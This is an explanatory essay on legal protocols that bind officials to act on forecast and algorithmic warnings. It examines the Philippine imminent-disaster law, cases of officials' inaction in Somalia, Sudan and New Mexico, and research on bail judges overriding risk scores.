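# Binding officials to act on algorithmic warnings

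## What it means for a warning to bind an official

A mandatory response protocol is a rule that fixes in advance what a public official must do when a warning reaches a set level. It specifies the level, the action, the official and the deadline. Governments can apply such a rule to any algorithmic warning, which is a statistical or machine-learned model's forecast or score that signals a coming harm. Weather bureaus forecast floods and typhoons days ahead, aid agencies forecast hunger, bank supervisors look for early signs of failure, and some police forces score the risk that a violent partner will attack again.

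A warning changes nothing until someone acts on it, such as by closing a road, sending money or moving a family. Usually that person may lawfully decline. This freedom to choose whether and how to act is called discretion, and officials use it for good reasons and bad ones. A mayor who knows that the upstream river gauge broke last week has good reason to doubt a flood forecast. Not wanting to shut the market just before an election is a bad reason to ignore the forecast, because it gives the mayor no information about the river that the forecaster lacks.

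An official overrides a warning by doing something other than what the warning or protocol calls for. An override is expert if the official has information that the warning is wrong, like the mayor with the broken gauge. It is political if the official lacks such information and acts for electoral, budget or reputational reasons, like the mayor with the election. Protocols exist mainly to prevent political overrides. But the mayor with the election can also claim that a gauge is broken, and a rule strict enough to stop that mayor will often stop the well-informed one too.

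### From data to action

In a hypothetical river town, a model uses data from gauges, rain radar and records of past floods to forecast, say, a 60 percent chance that the river will rise above 16 metres within three days. Somebody decided earlier that 60 percent is high enough to warrant a warning, so the forecaster sends one to the mayor. The mayor decides whether to evacuate the low streets. Police, bus drivers and shelter staff then have to carry out the decision, and they may fail to do so.

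People made choices all along this chain, not just at the mayor's decision. An engineer sited the gauges, a committee picked the 60 percent, and someone settled what the model should predict. That last choice matters because a forecast of wind and rain leaves the mayor to guess at the damage, whereas impact-based forecasting estimates the damage itself, such as how many homes will flood. PAGASA, the Philippine state weather bureau, signed an agreement with the aid group Oxfam Pilipinas in July 2026 to strengthen impact-based forecasting, partly to support the disaster law described below (Oxfam Pilipinas, 2026).

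Lead time is the time between a warning and the predicted harm, and everyone in the chain uses some of it. If the forecaster takes six hours to check the numbers and the mayor takes a day to consult, the bus drivers have only the remaining time to act.

The forecast can also be wrong, producing either a false alarm (a warning with no flood) or a missed event (a flood with no warning). The number of false alarms to expect depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs overall. When a harm is rare, even a good model can give several false alarms for each correct warning.

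### The parts of a protocol

To turn a warning into an obligation, a protocol must specify the trigger, the action, the responsible official, the deadline, the permitted exceptions and the record to be kept.

A trigger is the preset level of a forecast, score or measured indicator at which a response is due. For Philippine typhoons, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund uses a wind speed of 185 kilometres an hour. In November 2025 the Philippine weather agency, PAGASA, forecast that Typhoon Uwan, known internationally as Fung-wong, would peak at about 195 kilometres an hour. ReliefWeb's *Typhoon Fung-Wong* (2025) reports that the fund activated its plan on 6 November, three or four days before the expected landfall, with nearly US$6 million for five UN agencies.

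Other triggers depend on a measurement. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2026) reported that during the 2026 monsoon floods, the Marikina River in Metro Manila rose to 15.90 metres at one gauge and set off the first alarm level. A measured water level is harder to dispute than a forecast, but it comes later because the river has already risen.

Either kind of trigger can fail to match the real harm. A slow, wet storm with winds of 150 kilometres an hour might flood as many homes as Uwan but release no money from a fund triggered only by wind speed. Basis risk is the chance of such a mismatch, in which money or action comes when it isn't needed or doesn't come when it is.

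The action a warning requires has to be specific enough that an outsider could tell whether it happened. No one could show that an official had broken an instruction to "take appropriate measures". Under the Philippine Red Cross's typhoon protocol, staff and volunteers fit kits that strengthen houses before the storm, and an inspector can count how many were fitted. The duty should also fall on one named office, because if it falls on "the authorities", each of them can wait for the others to act.

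An agency can meet a deadline for approving payment while families are still waiting for the cash, so the deadline should apply to when the cash arrives. The Philippine welfare department and the UN's World Food Programme sent out cash ahead of Uwan. In follow-up monitoring across five provinces, WFP (2025) found that 68 percent of respondents had received it before landfall. That is a good result by the standards of disaster relief, but the money seems to have come late for about a third of respondents.

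A protocol allows expert overrides through its permitted exceptions. A careful drafter would state who may invoke an exception and what evidence they need, such as a failed gauge or a newer forecast, and would exclude catch-all grounds such as "other considerations".

Keeping a record makes the rest of the obligation enforceable. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2026), which covers the Red Cross protocol's use before Uwan, is a modest example. It lists a trigger date of 4 November 2025, a lead time of three days, a budget of 20,725 Swiss francs and 880 people assisted. The period of activity it covers starts on 7 November, so readers can ask what happened in the three days after the trigger date.

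Most of these schemes also need pre-arranged finance, which is money that a donor or treasury commits before any warning and releases when the trigger is met. *Anticipatory Action*, a 2024 briefing note from the UN offices for humanitarian affairs (OCHA) and disaster risk reduction (UNDRR), says that acting ahead of a disaster works best when the parties have already agreed on activities, triggers and decision rules, because this agreement guarantees that the money is released quickly.

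### How strongly a protocol can bind

Two protocols with the same trigger and action can still bind an official to very different degrees. The table shows the same river town and forecast under different rules, ordered from loosest to tightest.

| Rule | What happens when the forecast crosses the trigger | If the mayor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | The mayor may order an evacuation | No evacuation, and no breach of the rule |
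| Duty to reply | The mayor must answer the forecaster within 12 hours, and any answer will do | No evacuation; the mayor has broken a duty to answer |
| Duty to comply or explain | The mayor must evacuate or publish reasons for not doing so | No evacuation; the mayor has broken the duty |
| Default action with a recorded override | Evacuation starts after 12 hours unless the mayor cancels it and signs the reasons | Evacuation |
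| One-way override | The model's output sets the evacuation zone; the mayor may enlarge it but not shrink it | Evacuation of the model's zone |
| Plain duty to act | The mayor must order the evacuation | No evacuation; the mayor has broken the duty |
| Self-executing rule | The evacuation order takes legal effect at once, with nobody's signature | The order is in force |
| Machine action | Barriers close the riverside road by themselves | The road is shut |

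A power to act gives the mayor legal cover but does not require the mayor to act. American governors have such a power. The Associated Press' *Before a natural disaster, a governor's order can free up the National...* (2026) describes how a governor can sign an emergency order before a hurricane arrives, which frees state agencies to help local governments and suspends state rules that would get in the way. A duty to reply adds only an obligation to answer, which the mayor could meet by writing "noted". Under comply-or-explain, the recommended action becomes the standard, and a mayor who departs from it must give a public reason.

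Under a default action rule, the buses leave unless the mayor stops them, which the mayor may do for any reason he or she is prepared to sign. A one-way override lets officials raise the assessed risk but not lower it. Spanish police work under such a rule with VioGén, a system that scores the risk of further partner violence. A plain duty goes further and requires the mayor to take the action the rule names, whatever he or she thinks of the danger.

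A self-executing rule takes effect without an official's decision. Germany's "emergency brake" of 2021, for example, put pandemic restrictions into force in a district once its infection rate had stayed above a set level. Such a rule still works only if people obey it. Machine action removes even that requirement, as when automatic braking stops a train whose driver has missed a signal.

The rows are ordered by how much say the official keeps, but the right-hand column does not follow that order. A plain duty is stricter in law than a default action, yet if the mayor freezes or refuses, the town is not evacuated, and the remedy is a court, probably after the flood. Under a default action, the town is evacuated even if the mayor freezes. A drafter whose main worry is hesitation may therefore get more from a default with a recorded override than from a plain duty, and the mayor with the broken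 gauge can still step in. However, a bad forecast at three in the morning also triggers an evacuation unless somebody is awake to cancel it.

Strictly speaking, only the rules from default action downwards are mandatory response protocols, because the looser ones do not require the action itself. Statutes rarely fit in a single row. Legislators may bind officials tightly on money but leave the decision to them, or bind one official and not another, and the only way to tell is to check the verb in each provision.

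### The Philippine law on imminent disaster

The Philippines gets about 20 typhoons a year. Before 2025 its main emergency instrument was the state of calamity, which is normally declared after damage occurs. The Joint SDG Fund, a UN financing body, describes this as a policy gap that kept officials from acting sooner. In March 2022 the national disaster council resolved to seek a way to declare an emergency based on a forecast, according to the explanatory note to *S. No. 2643* (Estrada, 2024), an earlier Senate bill. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed the eventual law, *Republic Act No. 12287* (Congress of the Philippines, 2025), on 12 September 2025.

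Aid organisations welcomed the law but described it differently. The Philippines Humanitarian Country Team (2025), a UN-led group of relief agencies, called it the first law of its kind in the world and praised it for "empowering" the authorities to act early. The World Food Programme used the same verb in *Philippines passes landmark legislation on anticipatory action to protect communities*. But Save the Children Philippines wrote in *Humanitarian NGOs Welcome New Philippine Imminent Disaster Law* (2025) that the law "mandates" government agencies to act before impacts peak. Empowering and mandating are at opposite ends of the table above, and the law's clauses show which word is accurate.

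Section 6 does impose a duty. When a highly probable disaster approaches, the national or regional disaster council "shall" conduct a pre-disaster risk assessment, which combines the forecast with what the council knows about the people and property in the disaster's path. The assessment covers only hazards that somebody can model and forecast, such as floods, typhoons, droughts, heat waves and storm surges. It must classify the expected impacts as severe, which the Act defines as major, large-scale and possibly catastrophic damage, with an expected collapse of social and economic systems. The definition doesn't specify a wind speed or water level. A tangled passage seems to let assessors find a threat severe even where the forecast falls below the established thresholds, if local conditions make the place fragile.

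The assessment must also show a lead time of three days, which may extend to five, so that governments have time to act. This works well for typhoons but badly for flash floods. Section 3 defines lead time as anything from hours to days, but a flood with twelve hours' notice would still appear to fail the three-day condition in section 6.

**The declaration.** Under section 5, the President "may declare a State of Imminent Disaster" on the national council's recommendation. Governors and mayors may do the same for their own areas on the recommendation of a regional council. This is a power to act, the loosest rule in the table. The Act does not require a declaration when both conditions are met, and a President who receives a recommendation does not have to follow it, answer it or give reasons for setting it aside.

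The official also cannot easily use this power alone. On an ordinary reading, a mayor convinced that a storm will wreck the town needs the regional council to recommend a declaration first, and no clause expressly requires the council to do so. At national level, the defence secretary chairs the council, so the recommendation comes to the President from a member of the cabinet.

Once a declaration exists, the disaster councils may spend public funds on the early measures listed in section 9, including public advisories, evacuation (forced if need be), food stockpiles, and support for the poorest. Section 10 is firmer. Local governments "shall" put early action into their regular disaster plans and budgets, national agencies must do the same, and officials "shall" immediately disburse the funds they have identified. Spending has to rise in steps with the forecast severity, the lead time and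 the expected damage. Congress left the size of the steps to the implementing rules, which had to balance speed against "fiscal prudence".

Congress also planned for false alarms. Under section 11, if the hazard does not arrive, unspent local money goes to a trust fund and unspent national money returns to the Treasury. The welfare offices are responsible for storing any food already bought, and contractors are entitled to fair payment for work done. The Act does not penalize an official who declares in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

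Officials have less freedom to prolong a declaration than to withhold one. If a new assessment finds that the projected impacts no longer meet the test, the council "shall" recommend lifting the declaration immediately. If the hazard strikes, the state of imminent disaster ends automatically under the last sentence of section 7, which is the only rule in the Act that acts on a declaration without a decision by an official.

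Section 12 makes it a crime to maliciously create or spread false information, including hazard information, from spurious sources, or to manipulate assessment reports "to support improper declaration" of an imminent disaster. A court can impose a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 pesos (very roughly US$800 to US$8,000), six to twelve years in prison, or both. A convicted public officer can never hold office again.

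Neither offence covers an official who suppresses a true warning. Someone who pressures the assessors to exaggerate a storm risks prison, but pressuring them to understate it is not an offence under the second limb, because no declaration follows. The Act preserves the offences in the country's 2010 disaster law, including dereliction of duty that leads to loss of life. However, an official can only be guilty of dereliction if they had a duty, and section 5 doesn't create one.

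The reporting clause also does more to check declarations than failures to declare. Under section 8, the Office of Civil Defense monitors the areas that the President has placed under a declaration, and other agencies report to it on local declarations, the use of funds and the losses avoided. Nobody has to report a recommendation that a President or mayor turned down. Legislators understandably worried more about improper declarations, which release public money quickly, than about missing ones. As a result, the law protects far more against acting without cause than against failing to act when there is cause.

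### The rules and the first two storm seasons

The implementing rules were due by 11 November 2025, 60 days after the Act's approval. The Office of Civil Defense finished a draft in October at a five-day workshop, where its head spoke of early action "based on predefined triggers", according to Manila Bulletin's *OCD finalizes IRR of Imminent Disaster Act* (2025). WFP's December brief said the draft was awaiting final approval from the national council's executive committee. On 18 September 2026, a year after the President signed the Act, an item on Oxfam Pilipinas' *Anticipatory Action* page welcomed the rules' approval.

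Uwan arrived in the meantime. On 6 November 2025, the day the UN fund's trigger was met, Marcos declared a state of national calamity, the older instrument, citing both the damage from Typhoon Tino two days earlier and the expected effects of Uwan (SunStar, *PH placed under state of national calamity*, 2025). Two days later the defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, called on governors and mayors to evacuate people early. The headline of the Inquirer's *Teodoro orders proactive response to Uwan* (2025) uses "orders", but the article uses "urged". Early evacuations did go ahead, but because local officials had discretion, the timing depended on how each of them interpreted the urging.

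August 2026 looked similar. Xinhua's *88 areas in Philippines declare state of calamity* (2026) reported that 88 cities and municipalities had declared a state of calamity over monsoon rains and cyclones by 21 August, with more than half the villages of Pampanga province still under water. Radyo Pilipinas' *DILG, pinapaigting sa LGUs ang preemptive evacuation* (2026) reported that at the end of the month the interior department again reminded local governments to carry out pre-emptive and forced evacuation at once in places at high risk of flooding. There seems to be no public report of an imminent-disaster declaration in 2026, though a small town's executive order could easily go unnoticed.

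It would be unfair to conclude much from that, because the spending steps in section 10 depend on the implementing rules, and without them a mayor could not know how much the town could spend under a declaration. The storms after September 2026 will be the first real test of whether Philippine officials will use the power.

### The case for writing early action into law

The IFRC, which advises governments on disaster law, makes the fullest argument for legislation in *From Alert to Action*. It says laws and policies work by "dictating who takes action, when, and how", so that officials know their roles beforehand and don't lose lead time to confusion or duplicated work. Legislation can also oblige a government to budget for early warning and early action every year, which makes the work less dependent on foreign aid. The IFRC wants legal frameworks to specify the triggers that release money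 before a disaster. Finally, it argues that a statute can help keep people from being left out by requiring agencies to send warnings through many channels and plan for remote communities, and by giving disabled and older people a part in the design.

Much of this is persuasive, and the Philippine experience supports the point about money, since officials there had trouble spending on a forecast until Congress gave them authority. But the IFRC is more confident than its evidence warrants. Its brochure refers to research showing that early action works better and costs less than late action, but names no study. OCHA and UNDRR also cite favourable evaluations, but caution that the benefits vary by country, hazard, activity and timing. Even solid proof that early action is worthwhile would not show that statutes bring it about. Before Uwan, the UN fund and the Philippine Red Cross both acted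 on triggers they had set by agreement, not by statute.

Those agreements have limits. The Red Cross protocol reached only 880 people. A charity cannot order a forced evacuation or release money from a provincial budget, and its donors may not renew their funding. Action on the scale of a typhoon requires the state, and officials generally need legal authority to spend public money on a disaster that has not happened yet.

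Legislation is slow, and a trigger written into a statute stays fixed while the models improve. The usual solution is to leave the numbers to implementing rules. The Philippine Congress did that, and the rules took about a year. The IFRC partly allows for this problem, since its guidelines treat laws, plans and standard operating procedures as parts of one framework, so not everything has to be in the statute.

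The IFRC's argument also leaves open the hardest choice, which is whether to give a mayor the power to evacuate or a duty to do so. A law that sets out who acts, when and how could do either, and the brochure's case for clear roles and steady funding would support either.

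## Why officials hold back after a warning

Whether mayors need a legal duty to evacuate or only the power to do so depends on why they fail to use the powers they already have. A duty might help if a mayor is waiting for an election to pass, but it won't help much if the town has no buses.

### Four reasons for inaction

Take the river town again, with its 60 percent chance of a flood within three days and a mayor who does nothing.

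A mayor may doubt the forecast, perhaps because a gauge is broken or because the last two warnings were false alarms. A mandate makes the mayor act whether or not the doubt is justified, which saves lives if the forecast is right but causes a needless evacuation if it is wrong.

A mayor may also believe the forecast but weigh the harms of evacuating against the harms of staying differently from the people who set the trigger. Suppose evacuating the low streets costs $1 million and would prevent $1.5 million of harm if the river flooded. If the chance of a flood is 60 percent, the expected saving is $900,000, so on these figures it is better not to evacuate, even though a flood is more likely than not. People will dispute the figures, especially the value of a life and how many frail patients might die on the evacuation buses. A mandate settles the dispute by replacing the mayor's judgment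 with the legislature's, which is an improvement only if the legislature judged the harms better or had a stronger right to judge them.

Mandates are mainly meant to counter political and budget incentives not to act. A mayor who accepts the forecast and the value of evacuating may still hold back before an election because shutting the market would anger traders. A legal duty makes inaction riskier for the mayor and lets traders blame the law for the closure.

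Finally, the mayor may lack the authority or the means to act. A mandate alone can't fix this, and it may make the mayor liable for failing to do something impossible. Drafters also have to provide the legal authority, the staff and the money, which usually comes from pre-arranged finance.

It is often hard to tell which reason led an official to hold back. The official's own explanation is weak evidence, because blaming a staff shortage sounds better than admitting to not wanting to upset hotels. It helps to know whether the official recorded doubts before the harm occurred, whether anyone asked for more staff, and whether the shortage ended once the public was watching.

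*Learning from the past in moving to the future* (Coughlan de Perez, Berse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed twelve of the deadliest and costliest weather disasters since 2000. It found that forecasts existed before every one, and that the larger failures were in communication and response. A mandate to act on warnings would have been a suitable remedy for some of these failures. In northern India in 2013, the weather department forecast extremely heavy rain a day ahead, but the Uttarakhand state government issued its own alert more than 30 hours after the department's. Before Typhoon Haiyan the same year, the Philippine weather agency warned of a storm surge two days ahead, but many residents didn't know what the term meant, a problem that a mandate on officials would not have solved.

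The review relied on secondary accounts and picked its cases by deaths and damage, so it leaves out warnings that officials acted on successfully and can't show how often they hold back. In *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (2026), Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues also find several causes in the history of warning systems: gaps in communication, local capacity, financing and political will. A mandate alone directly addresses only political will.

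### The argument for binding officials

The argument for mandates starts with timing. If a mayor shuts a market after a flood warning, traders lose a day's takings at once and know whom to blame, while the benefit comes later and only if the river rises. Evacuations and road closures present the same problem. It is less of a problem when people like the early action, and a mayor who hands out cash before a typhoon probably won't lose many votes for it.

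A second premise, that nobody sees the harm an official averts, holds when the action prevents the event itself, as when a supervisor closes a bank before a run or an aid agency feeds a district before it starves. Success then looks just like a false alarm, and the official may be blamed for one. But after an evacuation the flood still comes, and everyone can see the water in the empty homes.

Third, voters are thought to reward relief more than prevention. The best-known evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared American data on disasters, government spending and election returns, county by county. It found that the president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief, but found no such gain for preparedness spending. *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (Malhotra, 2012) reports that in the 1988–2004 data, doubling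 relief payments before an election raised the incumbent's vote share by about half a percentage point on average. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, so officials have an incentive to favour the less useful kind of spending.

These findings may not fully carry over to warnings. The study concerns presidents and preparedness budgets, which most voters never hear about, whereas an evacuation order appears on every phone in town. Voters may fail to reward preparedness because they don't notice it, in which case publicity might help as much as compulsion. The data are also observational, and a White House could steer relief towards places where its party was already gaining. Half a point matters only in a close race. Voters can also punish inaction. Valencia's regional president resigned in 2025 after a year of anger over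 the 2024 flood. But officials face that anger only if the disaster happens, and they may gamble that it won't. Bank supervisors and aid officials never face voters, although the ministers above them usually do.

The last premise is that officials who sincerely plan to act on a warning will change their minds when the time comes. For example, a mayor might promise in January to evacuate whenever the forecast reaches 60 percent, but prefer to wait for the next forecast when it does so in August and the market is full. A rule adopted in January would prevent the mayor from waiting.

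The general theory behind this comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977). In their two-period model, people look ahead, so their choices in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. A government that fixes the second-period policy in advance takes this effect into account, but one that waits until the second period ignores it, because the first-period choices have already been made, and picks a different policy. People foresee this and adjust their first-period choices. Everyone can then end up worse off than under a fixed rule, even though the government chose as well as it could at each moment.

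"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government says it will never build levees to protect them. Once the houses are up, levees become worth building. People expect this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for levees unless a law prohibits the houses.

Kydland and Prescott's case for rules applies even to a well-meaning government with no election to win, but only if other people act beforehand on what they expect officials to do. A bus company, for example, will keep drivers on call for an evacuation only if it expects the mayor to order one, so a mayor known for hesitating will have fewer buses when the river rises. Where nobody makes such preparations, Kydland and Prescott's argument gives no reason to bind the mayor, and the case for doing so rests on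 the mayor's political incentives.

The mayor's change of mind in August may also be sensible. Forecasts usually improve as a storm approaches, and waiting six hours can be worth the lost lead time. From outside, waiting for a better forecast looks the same as losing one's nerve. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple, so that any departure would be obvious, and hard to change except in emergencies. A typhoon is an emergency by most definitions, so their paper gives weak support for removing discretion during one. Legislators can also suspend a mandate they passed in a quiet year when its trigger is about to close the beaches in their own districts.

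### What a decision maker gains by keeping some discretion

Even if all four premises hold, binding an official completely may be a mistake when the trigger depends on reports from people with an interest in the outcome. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, models a decision maker who relies on an informed party with such an interest. For example, a town seeking money from a relief fund knows how badly off it is, but wants as much as possible either way. The fund can follow a fixed rule in some share of cases and leave the rest to a human who reads the town's report and pays what seems right.

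If the rule decides every case, the fund can't count on learning anything from the towns' reports. Every town will send whichever report pays the most, and if all reports pay the same, a town has no reason to be truthful.

Suppose the rule decides half the cases, paying in full for a report of "high" need and nothing for "low". Towns will use both reports only if each brings the same payment on average, so the human deciding the other half would have to pay in full for "low" and nothing for "high". A human who pays according to need would do that only if certain that the "low" reports came from the badly hit towns. The reports therefore reveal which towns were badly hit, but with the words reversed.

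In this simple version, the rule pays the wrong towns in its half of the cases. Iakovlev's best mechanism relies less on discretion. The rule decides most cases, and occasional human decisions keep the reports informative enough for the rule to work.

The result assumes that the towns won't all send the same report, though none of these mechanisms can rule that out. It also has little bearing on a trigger computed from satellite images or river gauges that the town doesn't control. The human in the model wants to pay according to need, so the result can't be used to defend a mayor who is thinking about the election. Still, it suggests that a fund relying on local reports of damage or hunger should let an independent reviewer set aside the rule occasionally.

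### Somalia, 2011

The 2011 Somali famine is a standard example of a warning that governments and aid agencies failed to act on in time. In August 2010, two monitoring bodies, the American-funded FEWS NET and the UN-run FSNAU, began warning of drought and hunger based on the effects of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific that tends to weaken East African rains. By March 2011, FEWS NET was warning of possible famine if the spring rains failed. The rains failed, and on 20 July the UN declared a famine in two southern regions. Donors greatly increased their funding only after the declaration. Estimates of the number of deaths range from 20,000 to 250,000.

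Coughlan de Perez and colleagues attribute the inaction to poor access and to the legal and reputational risks for agencies on the ground. They found that the forecasters had communicated the threat clearly, so doubt about the forecast doesn't explain the delay well. The two largest agencies able to deliver food had also left, CARE in 2009 and WFP in 2010. Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, controlled much of the south and restricted aid. Under American counter-terrorism law, an agency risked prosecution if its food or fees ended up with the group.

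Officials mostly lacked the power or means to act. A rule ordering WFP to deliver food when the forecast crossed a trigger would not have opened the roads. But the legal risk came from the law of a donor, the United States, which eased its restrictions in August 2011, within weeks of the famine declaration, while al-Shabaab still held much of the territory. It could presumably have done so earlier. Until then, American officials had given more weight to keeping aid away from al-Shabaab than to the forecast of hunger, probably in part because they feared blame.

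Somalia is a poor example of officials simply overriding a warning for political reasons. A mandate requiring aid agencies to act would mostly have failed. A mandate requiring donors to release money and grant legal waivers once the forecast reached a set level might have saved months, but only if someone could still deliver the food.

### Britain and El Fasher

Analysts foresaw an attack on El Fasher, a city in North Darfur, Sudan, long before it fell. Raymond (2026), in *Written Testimony* to a parliamentary committee, describes the warnings from Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, which he directs. The lab judged a full-scale assault by the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, to be likely by July 2023 and imminent by November 2023. A siege began in spring 2024, during which the lab issued nearly 70 reports. The RSF took the city in October 2025. The UN human rights office concluded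 that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days of the massacre, and the lab estimates that the killings may have reached 60,000. The lab's warnings were analysts' judgements from satellite images and open sources rather than a model's output, but they put officials in much the same position as algorithmic warnings do.

The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid, reports in *UK aid to Sudan* that in October 2024 Foreign Office officials drew up an options paper on protecting civilians. The options were an international protection mechanism, locally led protection, work on accountability and with armed groups, or more protection within ordinary humanitarian aid. The Foreign Office chose the last, which ICAI calls the least ambitious, and gave the International Committee of the Red Cross an extra £10 million for work that included protection. Officials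 told ICAI that they saw the value of locally led protection but that an overstretched country team couldn't take on a complex new programme.

Aid cuts cannot explain the choice Britain made in October 2024 unless officials saw them coming. Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025), summarising a Guardian story, said Britain had rejected a plan to prevent atrocities because of cuts to its aid budget. But in November 2024, a month after the options paper, the government doubled its aid for the Sudan crisis to £227 million. It announced the cut in the overall aid budget, from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income, in February 2025. Sudan's own allocation also fell later, and a member of the House of Commons International Development Committee challenged the minister over an 18 percent reduction.

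Earlier cuts better explain why officials held back. ICAI found that the Sudan allocation had fallen by 75 percent in the two years before the war, and that the Foreign Office let most of its key Sudanese staff go after evacuating Khartoum in 2023. The government blamed legal and operational obstacles for those departures. By 2024 the team was too small to do more, even with more money.

The staff shortage could be fixed. In ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026), the government reports adding more than 15 staff to its Sudan work, including advisers on atrocity prevention. It added them after ICAI's criticism and the fall of El Fasher. A witness also told a House of Commons committee that the Foreign Office lacked early-warning systems for Sudan when people raised the alarm. A protocol would have filled that gap, at least on paper, by naming someone who had to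 respond.

On this evidence, the British decision was mainly a failure of means, which ministers could have done more to supply. It was not an expert override, because officials cited a lack of capacity rather than a flaw in the warning. It was a political override only if leaving a team understaffed counts as a budget reason, which is debatable. A mandate that came with staff might have secured the locally led programme, but it could not have enabled Britain to create an international protection mechanism alone. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a British-backed Security Council resolution on protecting civilians that the other 14 members supported. It is also unclear whether any of the four options would have stopped the RSF.

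### Ruidoso, New Mexico

Ruidoso is a mountain resort that depends on summer visitors. The village and its smaller neighbour have some 10,000 residents, and that number more than doubles in summer, according to *Town Leaders Chided Residents for Warning of Flash Floods*, a ProPublica investigation (Streep and Yar, 2026). In 2024 two wildfires burned 25,000 acres above the village. Burnt slopes absorb little rain, and floods followed that summer. The state and the village commissioned reports that modelled further flooding along the river, and federal officials suggested moving parts of the town away from the water.

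Streep and Yar report that village leaders considered a relocation plan but went back to promoting tourism in 2025. On 30 June that year, Mayor Lynn Crawford complained on the radio about residents sharing flood warnings online, saying, "I don't know why they're so afraid." Eight days later, a flood killed three people at a riverside RV park, including two children from a visiting Texan family.

The abandoned relocation plan and the tourism campaign need separate explanations. The relocation plan was abandoned largely for lack of means. Insurance Journal's *New Mexico Village Rebuilds All Over Again After Record-Breaking Flash Flood* (2025) reported that the village had asked for $100 million in federal aid to turn flood-prone private land into public land, and was still replacing warning sirens that the fire had destroyed. Rosenthal's *Lincoln County, New Mexico, wants to turn flood-prone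 properties into public land* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the county was pursuing voluntary buyouts, which owners can refuse.

Of these cases, the tourism campaign comes closest to a political override. Crawford's reported remarks contain no evidence that the flood models were wrong. An official who had weighed the danger openly would have let visitors hear about it and decide for themselves, but Crawford criticised the residents who were telling them. That makes it harder to defend the campaign as a different weighing of the risk against the summer trade, which pays for most things in a resort. The incentives also fit the argument about voters unusually well, because local business owners vote in Ruidoso and the tourists in the RV park did not.

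Any account of the officials' motives is still an inference, and the village's leaders insist that they did all they could. Officials said that there was more rain than the ground could absorb. According to the Butler Eagle, one told reporters that it "could have been way worse because people did heed the warning".

Streep and Yar (2026) report in *Town Leaders Said They Were Prepared for Floods. First Responders Disagree* that for weeks the fire chief had declined to station extra water-rescue specialists near flood-prone areas, although off-duty specialists had asked to go. On 8 July the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 2:12 p.m. Dispatchers recorded the first flood rescue call at 2:25, and the chief called in the full department at 3:10.

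A protocol tied to the 2:12 warning could have required the full call-out nearly an hour earlier than it happened. It would have done less for the people in the RV park, because 13 minutes is very little time to clear a campsite. To protect them, the protocol would have needed an earlier trigger, perhaps a forecast of heavy rain over the burnt slopes, and officials would have had to close the riverside sites and position rescuers before the water rose. In a monsoon summer, that trigger would probably have been met on many afternoons when no flood came.

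## Do officials' overrides improve on the model?

The case for binding officials depends on their overrides usually making decisions worse. One mayor's record on one river can't show whether they do, because a town may get a serious flood warning only a few times in a decade. Better evidence comes from courts, welfare offices and police forces, where officials see thousands of risk scores and researchers can check many of the results. Most of these officials have little to gain politically from any single case, so the evidence shows how good their judgment is but much less about how elections affect it.

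### The missing outcomes

In child-welfare screening and bail cases, the official's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. When a screener decides not to investigate a call, no social worker visits the family, and often nobody learns whether the child was in danger. In bail cases, the stricter decision hides the outcome, since a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have come back for trial.

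Suppose a court has 200 defendants, and a risk score would release the 100 with the lowest scores. The judge also releases 100, but detains 12 of the low scorers and frees 12 high scorers instead. Of the judge's 100, 16 get into trouble before trial: 11 of the 88 low scorers and 5 of the 12 high scorers. If the judge had followed the score, the same 11 would have got into trouble, plus anywhere from none to all of the 12 detained low scorers. That total would be between 11 and 23, so the judge's 16 could be better or worse.

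The judge may have detained the 12 because of something alarming in their files, so they may have been riskier than the 88 who went free. One in eight of the 88 got into trouble. Assuming the same rate for the 12 would bring the score's total to 12 or 13 and make the judge look worse. If the 12 were riskier, that assumption would make the score look better than it is.

Warnings of bank failure share this problem, but flood forecasts mostly escape it, because the river rises or doesn't whatever the mayor decides.

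### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. Their study, which the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025, covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests triggered a recommendation to detain, which judges received in about 16 percent of cases.

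The judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain. The two kinds of override were almost equal in number, so the judges released 83 percent of defendants, when the algorithm would have released about 84 percent. Their choices differed from its recommendations mainly in which people to release.

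To fill the gap in the data, the researchers used the way the court assigns judges. Judges rotate through shifts, so for defendants arrested at the same time and place, it is close to chance which judge they get. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases come close to showing what would happen if all the low scorers went free. No judge releases quite all of them. The researchers therefore compared misconduct with release rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this at many score cutoffs and then calculated, for each judge:

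effect of overrides = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the court had released the same share of people strictly in order of score

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again. A positive result means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. Because the judge and the model release the same share of people, a lenient judge does not score worse for leniency, only for choosing the wrong people to release.

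On average, misconduct rose by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the published version. But when they made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the extended line, although it held up when they drew the line in several other ways.

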